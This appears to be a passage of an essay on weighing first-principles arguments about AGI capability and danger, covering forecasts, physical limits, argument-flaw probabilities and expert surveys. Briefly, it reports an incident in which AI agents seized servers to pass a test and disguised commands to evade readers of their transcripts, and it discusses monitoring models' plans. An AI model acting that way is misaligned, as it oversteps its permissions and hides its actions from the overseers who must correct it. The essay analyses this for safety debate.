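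| | Danger of AGI low | Danger of AGI high |
|---|---|---|
| **Language models are limited** | LeCun; Deep Dish, as regards extinction | Byrnes; Ruthenis |
| **Language models can go most or all of the way** | The optimists whom Ruthenis argues against | Cotra; Yudkowsky, if they do |

Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit neatly in either row, because their view doesn't depend on whether the models keep improving.

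The limits of language models are less reassuring if future systems won't share them. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Ruthenis agrees with the optimists that language models won't wipe out humanity, even if scaled up a thousandfold with the training methods of the time. Ruthenis argues that they are safe because they can't secretly plan towards goals as people can, and that this also keeps them from inventing new fields of science. The limit on risk and the limit on capability are "the same limit". Companies are trying to remove the limit on capability, so on this argument they will also remove the limit on risk, perhaps through a small design change that nobody recognises as important.

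If that is right, premise 2 offers safety only for as long as researchers fail at what they are trying to do. But the limit on capability and the limit on danger may be separate. A reader of the essay replied that language models could become powerful enough to take over human research while doing all their serious planning in words that people can read, which would make them much easier to supervise. The Hugging Face attack provides evidence for both sides. The agents planned in words, which let the investigators reconstruct their reasons. But nobody read those words in time, and the agents had disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts. Planning in words can therefore make a capable system less dangerous, but only if someone monitors the plans and the record is accurate.

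Byrnes worries for a different reason. If a brain-like AGI needs no more than a gaming GPU, as he estimates, it could appear suddenly and under a small group's control. The limits of language models would then make matters worse, because governments would be watching the largest data centres while the dangerous work went on elsewhere, and much of what researchers had learned about making language models safe wouldn't apply. If AGI needs a large data centre, the companies that build language models will probably build it too, and outsiders will have a better chance of anticipating it.

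LeCun agrees with Byrnes that AGI will come from a design other than the language model, but he is far less worried about it. His reasons, some of which he gave to Fridman in 2024, have little to do with the limits of language models. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, which evolution gave to some social animals and which engineers don't need to build into AI. He wants future systems to plan their actions by pursuing explicit objectives that include safety rules, so that a system could not choose a plan that broke them. He also expects progress to be gradual, with engineers making AI safer as they did jet engines.

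The first of these reasons is probably true but doesn't settle much. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no evident wish to dominate anyone, yet they took control of servers because it seemed useful for passing a test. The proposal for built-in rules is more promising because it targets this behaviour, but the rules would have to work as their author intended in situations the author never imagined. The comparison with jet engines depends on how bad the early failures are, because engineers made flying safe by studying crashes that left them and nearly everyone else alive.

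## How to judge a first-principles argument about AI

LeCun's case for calm and Yudkowsky's case for alarm both start from general principles. Few readers can check every theorem and calculation involved, but these arguments tend to go wrong when someone applies a sound result to a real system, and readers can find many such mistakes without redoing the mathematics.

### Six questions

The first question is which systems the limit applies to. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it trains (quoted in Marcus, *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*). Even if they are right, the limit doesn't automatically apply to today's models, which also learn from images and by reinforcement.

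A first-principles argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also rule out human intelligence. People can reason even though each neuron in a brain only passes on electrical and chemical signals. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a language model can't reason because each of its parts only multiplies and adds numbers, even if nobody can say exactly where the inference goes wrong. Van Rooij's theorem about learning human behaviour faces the same objection, because children learn to talk. A critic can rescue such an argument by naming something that brains have and networks lack, but then has to show that this difference matters.

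An argument passes this test if it rests on a limit that people share and haven't overcome. Nobody can predict twelve bounces of a pinball, so the chaos argument passes, but it doesn't show that machines are less capable than people.

Does the limit bind at the scale that matters? Here a reader needs numbers. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes an energy of at least

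kT ln 2

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A GPU that performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 2 kilowatts uses 10⁻¹² joules per operation, or about 350 million times as much. One operation erases many bits, perhaps thousands, so the true gap is smaller, but it is still enormous. Landauer's limit is real, and for now it says nothing about what AI companies can build.

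Some results hold only in the worst case. Airlines and oil refineries plan their operations with the simplex method, which finds the best plan under a list of constraints. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which the method takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, or about 10¹⁵ steps for 50 variables. On the problems businesses actually have, it usually takes only a few times as many steps as there are constraints. Anyone who relies on a worst-case result should therefore give a reason to think that ordinary cases are hard too.

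One way to test a first-principles argument about AI is to ask whether an engineer could remove one of its assumptions. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun gave inefficient learning as the reason there were no self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a system that learns purely by reinforcement, with no model of the world, would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times before it learned not to. That is a fair description of learning from nothing, but engineers can let the car crash in a simulation, start it off with recordings of human drivers, or keep it to streets they have mapped. Waymo's cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, in selected areas and with people who can help remotely. Removing an assumption often has drawbacks, and one drawback here is that the cars can't go everywhere a teenager can.

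The last question is what result would count against the argument, and whether anyone has seen that result. The claim that a model doesn't really understand what it writes is compatible with any behaviour, so no test can count against it. In October 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum made a more testable case. The writer put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%, and said language models were sure to fail at certain tasks, including playing a video game they had never seen. Eleven months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. That result is a reason to trust the argument behind the forecast less, although the games are much smaller than the commercial ones the writer probably had in mind, and a machine that can play them could still be far from AGI.

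### How earlier limits fared

Some first-principles limits have an excellent record. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the most that any engine can get out of heat. If the engine takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives off waste heat at T₂, both measured from absolute zero, the share it can turn into work is at most

1 − T₂/T₁

A heat engine that runs between steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 27 °C can turn at most 1 − 300/873, or about 66%, of the heat it absorbs into work. In two centuries nobody has built an engine that beats this bound, called the Carnot limit. The proof assumes nothing about the engine's design. An engine that beat the limit could drive an ideal engine in reverse, and the pair would move heat from a cold place to a hot one with no other effect, which nobody has ever seen happen.

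Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines left engineers a lot of room for improvement. Steam engines in his day turned a few percent of their heat into work, and the best coal-fired power stations now convert nearly half. His formula also limits efficiency, not output, so a company that wanted more power could burn more coal.

Claude Shannon's 1948 limit on communication has held up equally well. A channel with a bandwidth of B hertz, in which the signal is S/N times as strong as the noise, can carry at most

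C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second without errors. An ordinary telephone call used about 3,100 hertz. With a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, that allows about 31,000 bits per second, and the last modems to work purely over such calls ran at 33,600 on slightly cleaner lines. Then telephone companies began sending millions of bits per second down the same copper wires. They hadn't broken Shannon's theorem. The 3,100 hertz came from filters in the telephone network, and the new equipment bypassed them and used about a million hertz.

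Both theorems cover every possible design and give a number. Few arguments against AGI do either, which is a reason to be wary of comparisons between AGI and perpetual motion machines.

Shortly before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, the astronomer Simon Newcomb used correct mathematics to argue that a practical machine for carrying people through the air would need some new metal or new force. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but the area of its wings only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so a wing can carry twice the load by going 41% faster, and a light, powerful engine can supply the speed. The Wrights' aeroplane carried about 7 kilograms per square metre of wing, and a fully loaded Boeing 747 carries about 750.

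In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about the simplest neural networks. One limit it made famous is that a single unit can't compute XOR, the function that Malach's linear predictor could compute only by first writing down an extra bit. A unit outputs 1 when w₁a + w₂b > t, where a and b are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and t is a threshold. To compute XOR, it has to output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It has to output 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

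Minsky and Papert's theorems about the limits of single-layer networks still hold, but adding one more layer of units removes those limits. They knew that, but they guessed that larger networks would be no more interesting, and many readers took their book as a verdict on neural networks in general. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a practical way to train networks with several layers. Historians disagree about how much the book slowed the field, since computers at the time were also far too slow for large networks.

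If someone pushes a table, an object resting on it moves too. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that no text explains this, so a language model would never learn it, no matter how powerful it became. By 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly. The example was famous by then, and some models may have been trained on it, but they could also handle variations. LeCun had assumed that a model can learn a fact only from text that states it, but thousands of ordinary sentences about trays, carts and tablecloths imply this one. His wider claim, that language carries too little information for a full model of the world, doesn't depend on this example.

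Bold predictions of machine intelligence have been no more reliable. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. He reasoned that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, which computers could already do. In 1985 computers could still do very little of the work people do. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes several such swings between confident predictions and disappointment, and attributes them partly to how little anyone understands about intelligence. That lack of understanding is also a reason to doubt claimed proofs that machines can't be intelligent.

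Yudkowsky made a more extreme claim in a short story, which titotal quotes and examines. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps only as one hypothesis under consideration and not the leading one.

In a video shot at 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest has fallen about 2 centimetres by the third frame. Over that distance the Earth's gravity changes by less than one part in a hundred million, and the difference between Einstein's theory and Newton's is smaller still. A picture 1,000 pixels high can't show either effect. The frames would therefore fit Einstein's theory, Newton's theory and a rule that gravity is the same everywhere, and Einstein's equations are the most complicated of the three.

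Defenders of the claim reply that an ideal reasoner would consider every theory short enough to write down, and that general relativity would fit into a kilobyte of code. But a kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so the theory would be one of about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, and the superintelligence would still need telescope observations to pick it out.

Such cases don't show that experts who call something impossible are usually wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), itself a very confident forecast, recalls the experts who dismissed flight and spaceflight, but notes that enthusiasts have been wrong too, promising self-driving cars in 1958 and again in 2016.

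People also choose these cases because they make good stories. Suppose experts declared 1,000 things impossible and were right about 900 of them, and writers retell half of the mistakes but only one in fifty of the correct verdicts (the figures are invented). Readers then hear of 50 mistakes and 18 correct verdicts, and conclude that experts are wrong about three quarters of the time instead of a tenth. Events can also disprove a claim that something will never happen but can't finally confirm it, so a list of settled cases leaves out most of the claims of this kind that have been right so far. A list like this one can therefore illustrate how such arguments fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

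### When the argument itself may be wrong

None of the six questions would have caught Lord Kelvin's error about the age of the Earth. In the 19th century he calculated the age from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat, and got 20 to 40 million years. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the error to radioactivity, which heats the Earth and was unknown when Kelvin made his estimates. (Kelvin's former assistant John Perry had found another flaw in 1895. If heat moves more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the planet could be far older.) Kelvin could hardly have listed radioactivity among his assumptions, but he could have allowed for the chance that something was missing.

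Ord and his co-authors show how to do that. Let X be the event in question and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. An argument gives only the probability of X if the argument is sound, but the probability a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million, to the risk. The overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost none of it comes from the report's own calculation.

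One in a thousand is an optimistic rate for serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. A study of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mostly small errors in about 11% of statistical results. Physicists make mistakes too. The safety case for one American particle collider took around 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case after the collider had been running for five years. They closed the gap and still found the risk to be tiny.

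For the same reason, extremely small probabilities deserve suspicion. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, yet *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety study on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned such probabilities at a conference.

The forum writer's forecast of less than 0.1% for AGI by 2032 is far less extreme, but the calculation still changes it a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and that AGI would have a 30% chance of arriving by then if it is:

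0.001 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0309

The result is about 3%, or thirty times the original figure. Both inputs are guesses, so it helps to vary them:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Result if AGI then has a 10% chance | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 3.1% | 9.1% | 15.1% |

Every entry is above 0.1%. The writer was "upwards of 95%" confident in the forecast, which leaves up to a 5% chance that it is wrong. With a 30% chance of AGI in that case, the writer's own figures could give an overall chance as high as 1.6%.

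The writer could reply that 30% is much too high, because the figure should be what a well-informed person would expect without this argument. Someone who expects AGI around the middle of the century might say 5%, which gives 0.6% in the 10% case. Another commenter in the same discussion argued for a higher figure, because anyone told in 2018 what language models would be doing seven years later would have called it extremely unlikely. The writer answered that seven years of remarkable progress had not produced AGI. That is true, but it doesn't address the commenter's point that people are bad at judging what can happen in seven years.

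A better defence is to offer several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 9%. The Large Hadron Collider's safety study did this well, arguing that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably carry an electric charge, and that any stable, uncharged ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The forum writer also gives several reasons, including disappointing benchmarks, shortages of data and poor results from agents. But most of them depend on language models continuing to learn as they did in 2025, so one change in training could undermine several at once.

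Confident predictions of doom need the same treatment. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance that superhuman AI would kill everyone. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 30% chance of that outcome if it is, then the overall chance is

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.921

If an argument puts the risk of doom at 99%, but there is a 10% chance that it is flawed and the risk would be 30% if it were, the overall chance of survival rises from 1% to about 8%. With a 30% chance of a flaw, the risk falls to about 78%. The chance of a flaw may be even higher than 30%, because an argument for doom usually has many steps, covering what an AI would want, what it could do and whether anyone could stop it, and there is no record of similar cases to check it against.

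The same correction applies to both sides, but it matters more in practice when the original estimate was very low. Lowering the estimated risk of extinction from 99% to 78% would reassure nobody. But a government that had dismissed AGI by 2032 as a one-in-a-thousand chance might well make plans if the chance were one in thirty. For a moderate estimate, the correction hardly matters unless the argument is very likely to be wrong.

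If every argument might be wrong, though, someone could use this method to justify fear of anything. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They answer that nobody knows how it could, so *not* dropping the pencil looks just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the usual complaint about tiny chances of enormous harm doesn't apply to AI, because people claim that the probability of an AI disaster is far from tiny. People do claim this, but the formula can't show whether their claims are sound.

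The method also depends on inputs that have to be estimated separately. Ord and colleagues concede that the hardest input to estimate is the chance of the event if the argument fails, and people tend to fill it in with whatever they already believed. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong, the report's estimate of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

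### Trends and surveys

The formula needs an estimate from outside the argument, and natural places to look for one are measured trends and expert expectations.

Extrapolating a trend is attractive mainly because it doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but trends end. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 50 km/h, and in July 1976 an American SR-71 set a speed record of about 3,530 km/h. An exponential curve through those two points would put the record for 2049 at about 250,000 km/h, six times the speed needed to escape from the Earth. No crewed jet has officially broken the SR-71's record. Faster aircraft were possible, but friction made them dangerously hot and few customers wanted to pay for them. Dettmers's forecast about chips amounts to a claim that AI is near a similar point. We can't tell from the curve whether he is right, because it looks much the same until shortly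 before it bends.

A trend can also continue in something that has stopped mattering. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that test questions leak into training data. (Language models did most of the drafting of the review, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

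Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. In a survey published in March 2025 by the main American society of AI researchers (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, though people often cite the result as a finding about language models. It didn't cover when AGI would arrive or whether some new approach would produce it. So the result supports premise 2, that prediction alone won't be enough, much more than premise 3, that nothing else will work soon. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports a sample of 475 people, 67% of them academics and 53% in North America. Staff at the leading companies know more about unreleased models, but they also have more reason to be optimistic.

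Forecasts of a date are even more sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question adds the time it takes to put machines to work, but 69 years is a remarkable gap between such similar questions. Even with the same definition, different phrasing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The median for the first question was also 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement as stronger evidence than any one source. That seems only partly right, because the people behind all three follow the same news.

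Experts' short-term forecasts can be checked, and on AI benchmarks they have tended to be too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. Experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. A similar comparison found that both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

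It would be a mistake to shorten every AGI forecast in proportion. Developers work hard to raise benchmark scores, and an expert could be far too cautious about programming contests and about right on when a machine will run a company. Forecasters aren't always too low either. In its *AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026**

The group that runs an annual forecasting exercise reports that its participants' combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

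Survey results can also be misreported. *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute questions repeatedly. Readers pointed out a flaw in how the report described one result. The survey had asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to events, rather than how likely each scenario was. Someone who was certain that progress would be rapid, but expected 40% of the panel to disagree, would answer 60% for the rapid scenario. The institute later revised the report to address the problem.

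We will soon be able to check one expert forecast against the trend. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports that the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 6 hours in eight months. A result near 3.4 hours would support the experts' forecast, and one near 6 hours would be another case of experts underestimating progress.

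For longer-term questions, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans. One event they suggest is AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and the other is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine the assumptions behind forecasts that AGI is distant. People who expect AGI within a few years should also name a date after which the absence of such events would count against their forecast.
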